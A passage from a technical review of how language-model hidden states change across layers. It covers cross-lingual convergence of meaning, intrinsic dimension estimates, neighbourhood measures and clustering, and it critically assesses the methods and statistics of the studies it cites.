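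5. Find the best segmentation of the angular-distance profile for zero to five cuts by dynamic programming. Record the errors, the range of penalties that selects each segmentation and the five best alternatives.
6. Repeat the search with sloping segments and with the chord method. Where the results differ, report the range of layers and not a single number.
7. Divide the CKA matrix into contiguous blocks with the kernel cost, then cluster it without the contiguity constraint. List any layer that groups with distant layers instead of its neighbours.
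8. Resample the texts 1,000 times, drawing whole groups if the texts are related, and give the range that contains 95% of the results for each boundary.
9. Locate the boundaries separately for each text, or for small batches if single texts are too noisy, and plot how they are distributed over the layers.
10. Fit a smooth curve, such as a parabola, to the profile. Generate artificial profiles from it by adding the variation found in step 8, run the same search on them and check whether the real cuts reduce the error by more than the artificial ones do.
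11. If the profile is flat on both sides of a boundary, fit the S-shaped curve to the unsmoothed values and report the width in layers.
12. Repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the model and on a deeper model from the same family. Note whether each stretch keeps the same number of layers or the same share of the depth.

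## When do inputs with the same meaning converge, and when do they separate?

Evan Maunder, a reader of David Noel Ng's blog (dnhkng), gave a model the same sentence in English, Mandarin and Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits with no recognisable words. He computed the cosine similarity between the representations of the three versions at every layer. Ng reports in *LLM Neuroanatomy II* that they became similar within the early layers, stayed nearly identical through the middle and diverged again at the end.

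This looks like a convergence point followed by a breakout point, but Maunder had no unrelated sentence to compare with. Massive activations can make unrelated texts look similar, so a recipe and a contract might have given the same curve.

dnhkng added the missing comparison with a two-by-two design, in which two contents each appear in two languages. By layer 10, pairs with the same content in different languages were more similar than pairs with different content in the same language. But four inputs are too few for centring to work well. If four centred vectors have equal length, the average similarities of the three kinds of pair (same content, same language, neither) must add up to −1. A rise in one curve then forces at least one of the others down, even if nothing about those pairs has changed.

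### Eight languages and eight topics

The 64-sentence experiment is much larger. Its languages are English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Russian and Hindi, and its topics are science, poetry, history, cooking, law, medicine, sport and economics. For each sentence, dnhkng averaged the hidden states over the tokens at every layer, then compared all 2,016 pairs of sentences. He used Qwen3.5-27B and, in the first version of the post, also MiniMax M2.5 (62 layers), GLM-4.7 (92 layers) and GPT-OSS-120B (36 layers).

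In Qwen3.5-27B, the centred similarities fluctuate widely over layers 0 to 5. From about layer 10 to layer 45 of 64, sentences on the same topic in different languages are more similar than sentences in the same language on different topics. For example, the Hindi sentence about photosynthesis is closer to the Japanese one about photosynthesis than to the Hindi one about soup. After about layer 45, language again affects similarity more than topic does. Scatter plots of the two directions with the most variance show the sentences grouped first by language, then by topic, then by language again.

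The other models have the same broad pattern. dnhkng estimates that the late stretch takes about 15 layers in all of them, whatever their depth. This estimate is rough, since his own boundary for Qwen3.5-27B puts 19 layers in that stretch. Lombardo and colleagues similarly found that the late stretch did not grow in deeper Qwen2.5 models.

The post also gives one average per kind of pair for Qwen3.5-27B:

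| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, different language | 224 | 0.902 |
| Same language, different content | 224 | 0.891 |
| Both different | 1,568 | 0.829 |

The first two averages differ by only 0.011, so these figures alone are weak evidence that content dominates. The high value for unrelated pairs shows that most of the similarity comes from something all the sentences share.

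### Why some centred similarities must be negative

The post labels these averages as centred, but they are almost certainly raw, because the cosines of centred vectors average slightly below zero. For $n$ centred vectors of length 1,

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_i x_i\Big\|^2 = n + 2\sum_{i<j}\cos(x_i, x_j)$$

The cosines of all the pairs therefore add up to $-n/2$. With 64 sentences the total is −32, and the average over 2,016 pairs is −1/63, or about −0.016. The averages in the table combine to an overall average of 0.844. Centred vectors could have an average that high only if their lengths were very unequal, for example if one was far longer than the rest and pointed the opposite way.

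If some pairs are similar after centring, others must have negative similarities. Suppose the 224 same-content pairs average 0.5 and the 224 same-language pairs average 0. The same-content pairs contribute 112 to the total of −32, so the remaining 1,568 pairs must contribute −144, an average of about −0.09. These negative values mean only that the sentences are less alike than the average pair in this set, not that they have opposite meanings.

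By the same arithmetic, centring would change the raw averages of 0.902, 0.891 and 0.829 to about 0.36, 0.29 and −0.11, if they described a single layer whose vectors had equal lengths and were spread evenly around their mean. Content's lead over language would grow from 0.011 to 0.07, but the increase would not be further evidence that the lead holds for other sentences.

### How far the 64 sentences support the claim

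Each topic has only one sentence, in eight translations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a topic from the effect of a particular sentence. The science topic, for example, is a single statement about photosynthesis.

The translations also share more than meaning. English and French have similar words for photosynthesis and glucose, and the Chinese and Japanese sentences share characters, including those for "chemical". All eight cooking sentences list onions, carrots and beans in that order. The French sentences are missing accents, which could make their tokens less typical of French. Reporting the results for each pair of languages would show whether the effect is as strong for Arabic and Korean as for English and French.

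Averaging over tokens also favours topic. A sentence about soup contains many cooking words, and their average can reflect the subject without much information about how the words relate. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same topic and the same words but describe different events. A stricter test would check whether each sentence is closer to its own translation than to the other's.

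dnhkng also gives no error for layers 10 and 45 and did not test them on held-out topics. One could choose the boundaries using four topics and then check them on the other four, although a set of eight would still leave a lot of uncertainty. He calls the experiment a proof of concept and proposes repeating it on FLORES-200, a much larger collection of translations.

Even a perfect result would show only that the model represents content the same way across languages, not that it performs the same computations, because none of the sentences poses a problem to solve. dnhkng acknowledges that his data do not show that a model reasons identically in every language, although he calls these the "reasoning" layers, partly because of separate experiments in which he repeated them. Showing a shared computation would require, for example, moving an intermediate result from a Hindi problem into a French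 problem of the same kind and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

### English, Python and LaTeX

dnhkng repeated the comparison with 12 formulas, including kinetic energy and compound interest, each written as an English sentence, a Python function and a LaTeX equation. This gives 36 inputs and 630 pairs. Format dominated the early layers, the curves met at around layer 25, and same-topic pairs were slightly more similar than same-format pairs between about layers 27 and 33. From layer 52 onwards, similarity within each format rose sharply again.

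He concludes that the middle layers represent meaning independently of format, but a slight lead over about seven layers is much weaker evidence than he has for languages. He also claims that the formats share essentially no surface features, but Python and LaTeX do share some. Ohm's law is `V / R` in Python and `\frac{V}{R}` in LaTeX, and both versions of compound interest use $r$ and $t$. A model could match many of these pairs by their letters. Renaming the variables in one format would test this.

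Centring also complicates the comparison with the language experiment. dnhkng sees a much larger gap between formats than between languages, since same-topic pairs in different formats start below −0.2. Some of that difference may come from using three formats but eight languages. If inputs fall into equally spaced groups and nothing else distinguishes them, the centred cosine between groups is −0.5 for three groups and −0.14 for eight.

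### Input, concept and output spaces

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied the same question by decoding hidden states into word probabilities. They used Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. Each prompt gave four translations of single words, such as French words into Chinese, and then a fifth word for the model to translate. At each layer, they applied the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the hidden state, a method called the logit lens, and compared the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent.

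Neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and declined, while the Chinese word's rose slowly and overtook it near the end. The pattern was the same when the model filled in a missing word. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together, possibly because all the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with only 13% of the Russian ones.

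An obvious reading is that Llama-2 translates into English, thinks in English and translates back. Wendler and colleagues argue against it using a quantity they call token energy, which measures how closely a hidden state aligns with the vocabulary:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean squared cosine between } h \text{ and the rows of } W_U}{\text{mean squared cosine between pairs of rows of } W_U}$$

In the 80-layer version of Llama-2, token energy stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%. Much of the hidden state in the middle layers therefore lies in directions that hardly affect which word the lens reads. Wendler and colleagues propose three stages:

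| Layers of Llama-2 70B | Proposed space | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Input | Nearly uniform predictions (about 14 bits of entropy), low token energy |
| 41–70 | Concept | 1–2 bits of entropy, low token energy, English word ahead |
| 71–80 | Output | Low entropy, higher token energy, Chinese word ahead |

On this account, the middle layers represent concepts, and the English word gets a higher probability than the Chinese word because English tokens lie closer to those concepts. This fits the measurements better than the idea that the model literally translates into English, but the lens shows little about what the remaining directions contain. It also can't show where translations converge within the first 40 layers, because their hidden states could already be similar there without any readable word.

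### Changing the shared representation

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that a model maps different languages and kinds of data into one shared space, where inputs with related meanings lie close together. They combined similarity measurements with interventions because similar hidden states might be a by-product of training that has no effect on the output.

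The similarity measurements compared the last-token hidden states of 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations, using versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raw similarity exceeded 0.8 in the middle layers, but was at most about 0.25 higher than for non-matching English–Chinese pairs. The sample is much larger than dnhkng's, but the baseline is a weaker test. It shows that a sentence is closer to its translation than to a random sentence in the other language, but not that it is closer to its translation than to other sentences in its own language.

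To test whether the shared space affects the output, Wu and colleagues took the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while Llama-3 continued a Spanish or Chinese text. If the space is shared, an English direction should change the sentiment of the continuation. They report consistent success, but the effects are small:

| Text | No intervention | English direction, more negative | English direction, more positive |
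|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.159 |
| Chinese | 0.178 | 0.161 | 0.179 |

All four changes are in the intended direction, but the standard deviations over ten random seeds range from 0.022 to 0.032. If the seeds are independent, none of the changes reaches twice its standard error. Adding a Chinese direction for positive sentiment even lowered the score of the Chinese texts, to 0.153.

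The interventions in code and images had clearer effects. Wu and colleagues took 159 Python calls of the form `range(end)` and added the difference between the vocabulary vectors for "start" and "end" at layer 17 of Llama-2. At the best strength, this changed up to 67% of the calls to `range(0, end)`. In Chameleon, a model that processes text and images, they replaced the hidden states of one colour in a two-colour image with a vector made from colour words. The model then named the new colour and still named the other colour correctly in over 80% of cases at the best layers. This is good evidence that directions associated with English words can affect how a model processes other kinds of input, although the tasks were simple.

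Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested languages more directly with activation patching. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt that asked for a German word in Italian and another that asked for a French word in Chinese. The words stood for different concepts, such as "book" in the first prompt and "lemon" in the second. They then copied the last token's hidden state from the first prompt into the second, at one layer at a time:

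| Layer of the copied state | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "Book" in Italian |

The ranges overlap at layer 16, where the output shifts from one concept to the other. Between layers 12 and 16, copying the state changed the output language but not the concept. The last token therefore seems to receive the output language before the concept. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the reverse when models recalled facts.

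This experiment leaves open whether the model represents a concept independently of language, or represents "the German word for book" and applies a rule for German-to-Italian translation. To distinguish these possibilities, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for the same concept over several languages and inserted the average at the word to be translated. This improved translation, whereas the average should have been hard to use if each language had its own incompatible representation.

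The improvement is strong evidence of a shared component that the model can use, and Dumas and colleagues found the effect in several other model families. It does not show that the model normally uses only this component. Averaging can also help by removing ambiguity, since a word with two meanings in one language often has only one of them in another. The task was to translate single words, so the result is little evidence of how the model handles whole arguments or other multi-step computations.

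The patching result also weakens dnhkng's claim that language identity almost vanishes in the middle layers. From about layer 12 of Llama 2 7B, the last token's state contains enough information to determine the output language. That information could occupy only a few directions and so barely affect the average cosine similarity.

### Is the middle neutral or closer to English?

By 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether models process other languages through English. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites several studies as evidence that they do, while *Shared Doubt* (2026) finds no consensus and cites work by Shani and Basirat in which no language consistently dominates the middle layers. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether translations have similar hidden states with whether those states are close to English words. Translations can have similar hidden states in either case.

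Wu and colleagues found that the logit lens decoded the middle layers of Llama-2 and Llama-3 mostly into English, even when the input was Chinese. Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, showed the reverse pattern for English input. BLOOM, whose training data were more balanced, had no clearly leading language, and the closest tokens were often symbols with no clear meaning. Translations still became more similar in BLOOM's middle layers, so they can converge without one language dominating the logit lens output.

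These results undercut dnhkng's argument that the shared space is unlikely to be English because Qwen and GLM, which he describes as Chinese-dominant, have the same three stretches as the other models. The similarity profile could have the same shape whether the space is closest to English, Chinese or no language at all. He says he still has to measure how far each language lies from the centre.

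The choice of method matters too. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same hidden states: the logit lens; a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer; and a Gaussian mixture model, which estimates the region each language's hidden states occupy and assigns new states to the most likely one. The study as a whole covered up to 12 models and 27 languages.

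The logit lens gave English the most weight. The tuned lens favoured the languages of the task, but its training alone could produce this result, because it learns to predict the final layer's output. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for that reason. The mixture model found languages mixing at earlier layers and gave English less weight than the logit lens did. The gap was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, especially between 50% and 75% of the depth. In Apertus, the most multilingual model family in the comparison, both the mixture model and the logit lens gave English little weight.

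Training data therefore seem to affect how close the middle layers are to English, but the measured closeness depends on the method. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), reports that a shared space can form even without English-dominated training data. That space could still be biased towards English in models trained mostly on English text, which is how *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes it.

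Researchers also disagree about where language-specific information is. *LangFIR* (2026) cites evidence that it emerges mainly in later layers, whereas *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) answers "Everywhere" in its full title. Both could be right if the input's language is detectable in every layer but accounts for more of the variation in the representations near the output.

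### Similarity that stays high at the end

In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no separation in the last layers of the 24-layer Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. They wrote 400 short causal chains in English and Chinese, such as a toaster heating, bread toasting and an aroma spreading, and also wrote each chain in reverse, from the final effect back to the cause. They compared hidden states at the final token of each chain, using only pairs for which the model answered both versions correctly.

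The English and Chinese versions were the most similar pair at most layers. Chinese and reversed Chinese were the least similar pair in the middle layers, but all versions were fairly similar in the final layers. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shared understanding that the model reaches when its reasoning succeeds.

The similarity figures don't establish that. The study reports no comparison with unrelated chains, so a component shared by all inputs could account for the high final values. Linking convergence to success would also require a similarity profile for incorrect answers, which the study doesn't report. The position of the final token may matter too, because the text that follows it is much the same in every version, and the late hidden states may therefore encode similar predictions. dnhkng's averages, by contrast, include many positions where the next word belongs to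 a particular language.

The reversed versions may also have low similarity for the simpler reason that their final tokens come from different words than those of the forward versions. A forward chain ends with the aroma spreading and a reversed one with the toaster heating, while the forward English and Chinese chains end with translations of the same word. This difference could lower the similarity of a reversed chain even if the model represented the meaning of both orders equally well.

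Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat did behave differently in the two languages. It answered 91.0% of the forward English chains and 91.2% of the forward Chinese ones correctly, but reversing the order lowered its accuracy to 88.5% in English and about 76.5% in Chinese. It also put more attention on subjects in Chinese and on verbs in English. A model can therefore process two languages differently even when their hidden states at one position are similar. Not every model has the accuracy gap. Qwen1.5-7B scored 95.5% on the reversed chains in both languages, while Mistral-7B scored 93.8% in English and 81.5% in Chinese.

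### Why the reported depths differ

The experiments place the start and end of the shared stretch at different depths, partly because they define it differently.

| Experiment | Criterion | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| dnhkng, Qwen3.5-27B | Same-content pairs more similar than same-language pairs | Layer 10 of 64 (16%) | Layer 45 (70%) |
| Wendler and colleagues, Llama-2 70B | English word readable and ahead of the Chinese one | Layer 41 of 80 (51%) | Layer 70 (88%) |
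| Wu and colleagues, Llama-3 8B | English token ahead of the Chinese one for Chinese text | After layer 17 of 32 (53%) | Layer 31 (97%) |

The late start in the two lens experiments isn't evidence against earlier convergence, because a concept can be similar across languages before the unembedding can turn it into a word. Later, hidden states can begin to separate by language while the English word is still the most readable. The experiments also used different models, token positions and prompts, so the gap between 16% and about 50% can't measure how long a model takes to make a concept readable. Estimating that delay would require taking both measurements on the same hidden states, with unrelated pairs as a baseline and an error range for each boundary.

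## Do the dimension and neighbourhoods of the hidden states change at the same layers?

The dimension of the hidden states (how many directions they vary in) and their neighbourhoods (which inputs are near one another) both change around the middle of many models, though not always at the same layers. Some of the apparent changes come from the choice of texts. Researchers measure these properties as well as the similarity of matched pairs because the hidden states of two translations can move closer together while those of other inputs spread out, which makes pair similarity a poor guide to the shape of the whole set.

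### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a set of hidden states varies locally. If the states lie along a curve, one number locates each one, so the intrinsic dimension is 1 even if the model stores every state as 4,096 numbers. Entropy and the participation ratio count straight directions, so they are higher when the curve bends.

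A common estimator is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and its second-nearest, $r_2$. If points are spread evenly, the number within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, where $d$ is the dimension. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second one, which gives

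$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-d}$$

In one dimension, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, only about one in a thousand do. For $N$ points with ratios $\mu_i$, the most likely dimension is

$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}$$

The original procedure fits a straight line to the same law, as *The Intrinsic Dimension of Neural Network Ensembles* explains.

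Suppose six hidden states lie on a straight line in a 4,096-dimensional space, at positions 0, 1, 4, 6, 11 and 12. The state at 0 has its two nearest neighbours at distances 1 and 4, a ratio of 4. The ratios for the other states are 3, 1.5, 2.5, 5 and 6. The natural logarithms of all six ratios add up to 7.2, so the estimated dimension is 6/7.2, or 0.83, close to the true value of 1.

Noise also affects the distances to the nearest neighbours most, and it can make the data look higher-dimensional, just as a thread looks one-dimensional from across a room but three-dimensional up close. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with GRIDE, which compares the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours. With $k = 1$ it is the same as TwoNN. For large $k$ the ratio is close to $2^{1/d}$, because the larger ball holds twice as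 many points, so it is about 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.04 in twenty. Researchers usually try several values of $k$ and choose one in a range where the estimate barely changes.

### A peak in the middle layers

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Emily Cheng and colleagues applied GRIDE to OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per state. The inputs were 20-token excerpts, 50,000 each from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a mixed collection of text and code. The researchers estimated the dimension from the last token's state in each excerpt, in batches of 10,000.

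The estimated dimension was in the tens at most, far below 4,096. In four models it rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20, while in OPT the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The dimension rose again near the end in all five models, but it reached the height of the main peak only in OLMo.

When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each corpus, the dimension stayed low at every layer. Shuffling preserves token frequencies, so these alone don't explain the peak. But it destroys both grammar and meaning, so the control can't separate their effects. The peak was also absent before training, and it grew across Pythia's training checkpoints.

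The peak has appeared in other data. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension of LLM representations* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found it using TwoNN on 100-word Wikipedia passages. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of 19 to 22 in six smaller models, although their hidden states have between 768 and 2,048 coordinates.

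### How well one layer's neighbours predict another's

To find out whether neighbourhoods change at the peak too, Cheng and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance. For each input $i$, they found its nearest neighbour at layer $A$ and looked up that neighbour's rank by distance at layer $B$:

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i} \text{rank}_B\big(i, \; \text{nearest neighbour of } i \text{ at } A\big)$$

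The score is near 0 if neighbours at $A$ are also close at $B$, and about 1 if $A$ doesn't help predict $B$. Unlike CKA or neighbour overlap, it can change when $A$ and $B$ are swapped. For example, if $A$ stores a text's topic and length but $B$ stores only its topic, neighbours at $A$ are close at $B$, but neighbours at $B$ can be far apart at $A$.

Neighbours at layers around the dimension peak were the worst at predicting neighbours at the first layer. They also predicted neighbours at fewer of the later layers. The cut-off for a successful prediction was a score of 0.1, which is lenient because, with 10,000 inputs, it allows the nearest neighbour at one layer to have an average rank of 500 at the other.

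Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak roughly separates layers that process surface form from layers that process syntax and meaning. Their other evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained on each layer's states. From around the start of the peak, the probes became less accurate at recovering a sentence's length or the words it contains. Their accuracy at detecting swapped words, implausible words and reversed clauses, and at classifying sentiment and toxicity, levelled off within the peak.

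In most of the models the peak covers about 40% of the network, so a curve that levels off somewhere within it matches the peak only loosely. OPT is a better test because its peak comes much later. Its probes for surface information stayed accurate into later layers, and its probes for syntax and meaning levelled off later, both consistent with the later peak.

The edges of the peak are partly a matter of convention. The rule places the end at the nearest inflection point after the maximum and the start at about the same height on the other side, so even a smooth arch would have edges. Models whose peak started earlier tended to predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's start and the prediction error. The correlation uses 15 points from only five models.

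### Does the peak show a real increase in dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the true dimension of the hidden states should stay level or fall with depth. Nearly all network layers are Lipschitz maps, which means they can stretch distances by at most some fixed factor, and such a map cannot raise the dimension of its input. Yet the estimated dimension rises in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

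The theorem applies to a layer's entire input. A last-token state also receives information from other positions, so its dimension can rise without violating the theorem. More fundamentally, the estimates can't be taken literally, because a model with a finite vocabulary and a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, and a finite set of points has a strict dimension of 0 at every layer.

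The estimators therefore measure how the states are arranged at a particular scale. If a layer widens a narrow ribbon of points, the estimate can rise from 1 to 2 even though the ribbon was always two-dimensional. The peak can still mark a real change in how the states are arranged, but it doesn't show that the model has added degrees of freedom.

The choice of final words matters as well. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that ended in anything from one noun to 10,000 different nouns. With 1,000 nouns there are ten passages per noun. An estimate that compares the 8th and 16th neighbours may then compare a passage that ends in the same noun with one that ends in a different noun. For $N$ passages and $n$ nouns, this mixing begins when the rank $k$ of the farther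 neighbour reaches the number of passages per noun:

$$k = \frac{N}{n}$$

The effect can reverse a result. In Qwen3-8B, nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each type with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

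The central peak was fairly robust to these changes, appearing with many nouns and with few, and at every neighbourhood size. A sharp late peak appeared only in the mixed cases. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a passage's neighbours end in the same noun as the passage, but near the output this share falls to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the most varied sets. An estimate can therefore switch partway through the network from comparing uses of one word to comparing different words. Cheng and colleagues used excerpts with both common and rare final words, so this switch could have caused the late rises in their profiles.

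These results also weaken the claim that the peak layers have lost the information in the first layer. If uses of the same noun are still neighbours in the middle of the network, the states there still contain a good deal of information about the final word. The information imbalance could instead rise because the order of neighbours changes among texts with the same final word.

### From clusters by subject to clusters by answer

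In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) combined GRIDE with a clustering method that identifies regions where states are crowded together, without the number of clusters being set in advance. They took the last token's state at each layer of six models from the Llama2, Llama3 and Mistral families as the models answered 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test with 57 subjects. The models answered either with up to five worked examples in the prompt or after fine-tuning on similar questions.

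In the 32-layer Llama3-8b, the dimension rose from 2.5 after the first attention block to a peak around layer 16, then dropped sharply over the next three layers. The peak was 14 with no examples in the prompt, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. The number of clusters fell at about the same depth, from 60–70 to 10–20 when the prompt included examples.

They then scored how closely the clusters matched the subjects or the answers, with 0 for a chance-level match and 1 for a perfect one. The table shows the highest subject scores in the early layers and the answer scores from the second half of the network.

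| Model | Subject, no examples | Subject, five examples | Answer, five examples | Answer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | about 0.25 | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Llama3-70b | about 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | about 0.45 |
| Mistral-7b | below 0.18 | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.20 |

It is therefore fair to describe Llama3-70b with examples as changing once, from subject clusters to answer clusters, but this description doesn't fit the smaller models. With examples, the smaller models form clear subject clusters in early layers but almost no answer clusters in later ones. Fine-tuning them produces answer clusters, but the early subject clusters are much more mixed.

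Shared text in the prompts might explain the high subject scores. The worked examples came from a set with only five per subject. If each question's examples came from its own subject, as is usual for MMLU, all the five-example prompts in a subject contained the same five examples. The clusters at layers 3 to 7 could then reflect this repeated text instead of the model recognising the subject. Giving every question examples from an unrelated subject would test this.

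The answer clusters are also ambiguous. The answer is a single letter, which is also the next token, so the clusters could form because the model has worked out the answer or because it is preparing to output a letter.

Doimo and colleagues found the same broad pattern in another mixture of datasets, but Llama2-7b had no dimension peak even though its clusters changed halfway through the layers. The two changes can therefore occur separately. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), a later study of multiple-choice questions, found dimensions of 5 to 38 in models whose hidden states had 768 to 4,096 coordinates. These values agree with the low estimates, but dimension alone cannot confirm that clusters change from grouping by subject to grouping by answer.

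### Four phases from loops of neighbours

The methods above measure each layer separately or compare two layers at a time. Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, instead followed groups of neighbours through the whole network. They ran sets of 500 prompts through Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and used the last token's state from each prompt.

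At each layer they linked every prompt to its four nearest neighbours and looked for loops. For example, if prompts A, B, C and D are linked in a ring, with no link between A and C or between B and D, the ring surrounds a hole. A link between A and C would divide the ring into two triangles. The method counts triangles as filled, so the hole would disappear.

A technique called zigzag persistence follows a hole from one layer to the next through an intermediate network, built from the links that both layers share. A hole lasts as long as the algorithm can trace it through these networks, even if its exact members change, so small movements don't end it. The technique records the layer where each hole appears and the layer where it disappears. If most holes disappear quickly, the prompts are changing neighbours quickly.

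| Phase | What happens to the holes |
|---|---|
| Early layers | Many appear and soon disappear |
| Middle layers | New holes tend to last longest |
| Middle to late layers | Few short-lived holes appear, and many older ones survive |
| Last two or three layers | Many new holes appear and the old ones end |

The method gives four phases because it divides the stable stretch in two. Relations among prompts stabilise in the middle layers, and the model then makes small adjustments to them. In a test on Winogrande, a benchmark of ambiguous pronouns, removing five early layers reduced accuracy to near chance, while removing five layers after the middle had little effect.

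The border between the two stable phases is the least certain. One of the measures averages the share of a layer's holes that survive to or from every other layer, and can give distant layers more weight. Middle layers tend to score higher on it because they are never far from any other layer. Suppose a 32-layer model has no phases, and each hole has a 90% chance of surviving each step from one layer to the next. If the weights grow with the square of the distance, the measure is 0.30 in the middle and 0.11 at either end.

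The raw counts are better evidence. Long-lived holes tended to appear in the second half of Llama 3 8B, even though earlier ones had more layers left to survive in. The rapid changes at the start and end are clearer still, because they also appear in the measure that gives most weight to nearby layers. Gardinazzi and colleagues identified the phases from these curves and did not test for change points.

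### Entropy, curvature and invariance

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, studied the tokens within each prompt. Their main measure, prompt entropy, is the matrix-based entropy that dips in the compression valleys described earlier. They also computed dataset entropy from one average state per prompt. Prompt entropy dipped in Pythia's middle layers. It stayed high in BERT, where each token can attend to later ones, and was fairly flat in Mamba, which does not use attention.

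Skean and colleagues found that the drop occurred after a layer's output was added to the residual stream, while the outputs themselves were only mildly compressed. This fits the earlier explanation that massive activations cause the valley, since the large values stay in the stream without later layers writing them again.

Massive activations distort curvature less. It measures how sharply the path of hidden states turns from one token to the next. If $v_k$ is the step from token $k$ to token $k+1$ in a prompt of $L$ tokens, then

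$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{k=1}^{L-2}\arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\|v_{k+1}\|\,\|v_k\|}\right)$$

A massive activation at the first token affects only one of these angles. Over training, the path became smoother in Pythia's middle layers. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, where curvature fell steadily to a minimum around layer 23.

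To measure invariance, Skean and colleagues altered characters in each prompt and compared the hidden states of the altered versions. Their results do not show that any one range of layers is especially invariant. They treat a higher score on one measure, LiDAR, as a sign of greater invariance in larger models, but that score was lowest in Pythia's middle layers.

The middle layers produced better embeddings, the vectors that other programs use to classify, group or rank texts. On 32 tasks, the best intermediate layer beat the last by 2% to 16% on average, and it was often about halfway through the model. An earlier study, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), also found an advantage of at least 2%. Low entropy cannot be necessary for this advantage, because BERT's middle layers had the advantage without low entropy.

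### Where the measures agree

| Study | What changes | Inputs | Depth of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Dimension is high | Last tokens of varied excerpts | About 20% to 63% in most models, 53% to 72% in OPT |
| Doimo and colleagues | Dimension peaks, clusters merge | Last tokens of MMLU prompts | About 50% in Llama3-8b |
| Gardinazzi and colleagues | Neighbours change quickly again | Last tokens of varied prompts | Last two or three of 32 layers |
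| *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* | Curvature is lowest | All tokens in a text | About 48% in GPT-2 XL |

The middle layers differ from both ends in all of these results, but the two boundaries don't both fall at the same depths. The dimension peak starts at about the same depth as the early boundary that Lombardo and colleagues found with lenses, but it ends well before their late boundary at 79% depth. This is probably because a lens compares directions that help predict the next token, while dimension depends on all the variation between neighbours.

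Data and processing can also change the measured dimension within one model. Two of the studies applied GRIDE to last-token states from Llama-3-8B. Cheng and colleagues used raw states from excerpts with varied endings, while Doimo and colleagues used normalised states from exam questions. The heights and shapes of their dimension peaks are therefore not directly comparable, although both peaks cover the middle of the network.

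Token position may help explain a larger disagreement about which layers hold the most semantic information. Valeriani and colleagues found the most in a run of layers where the dimension is low, not where it peaks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that their own results differ partly because the earlier study averaged over tokens and used a different kind of probe.

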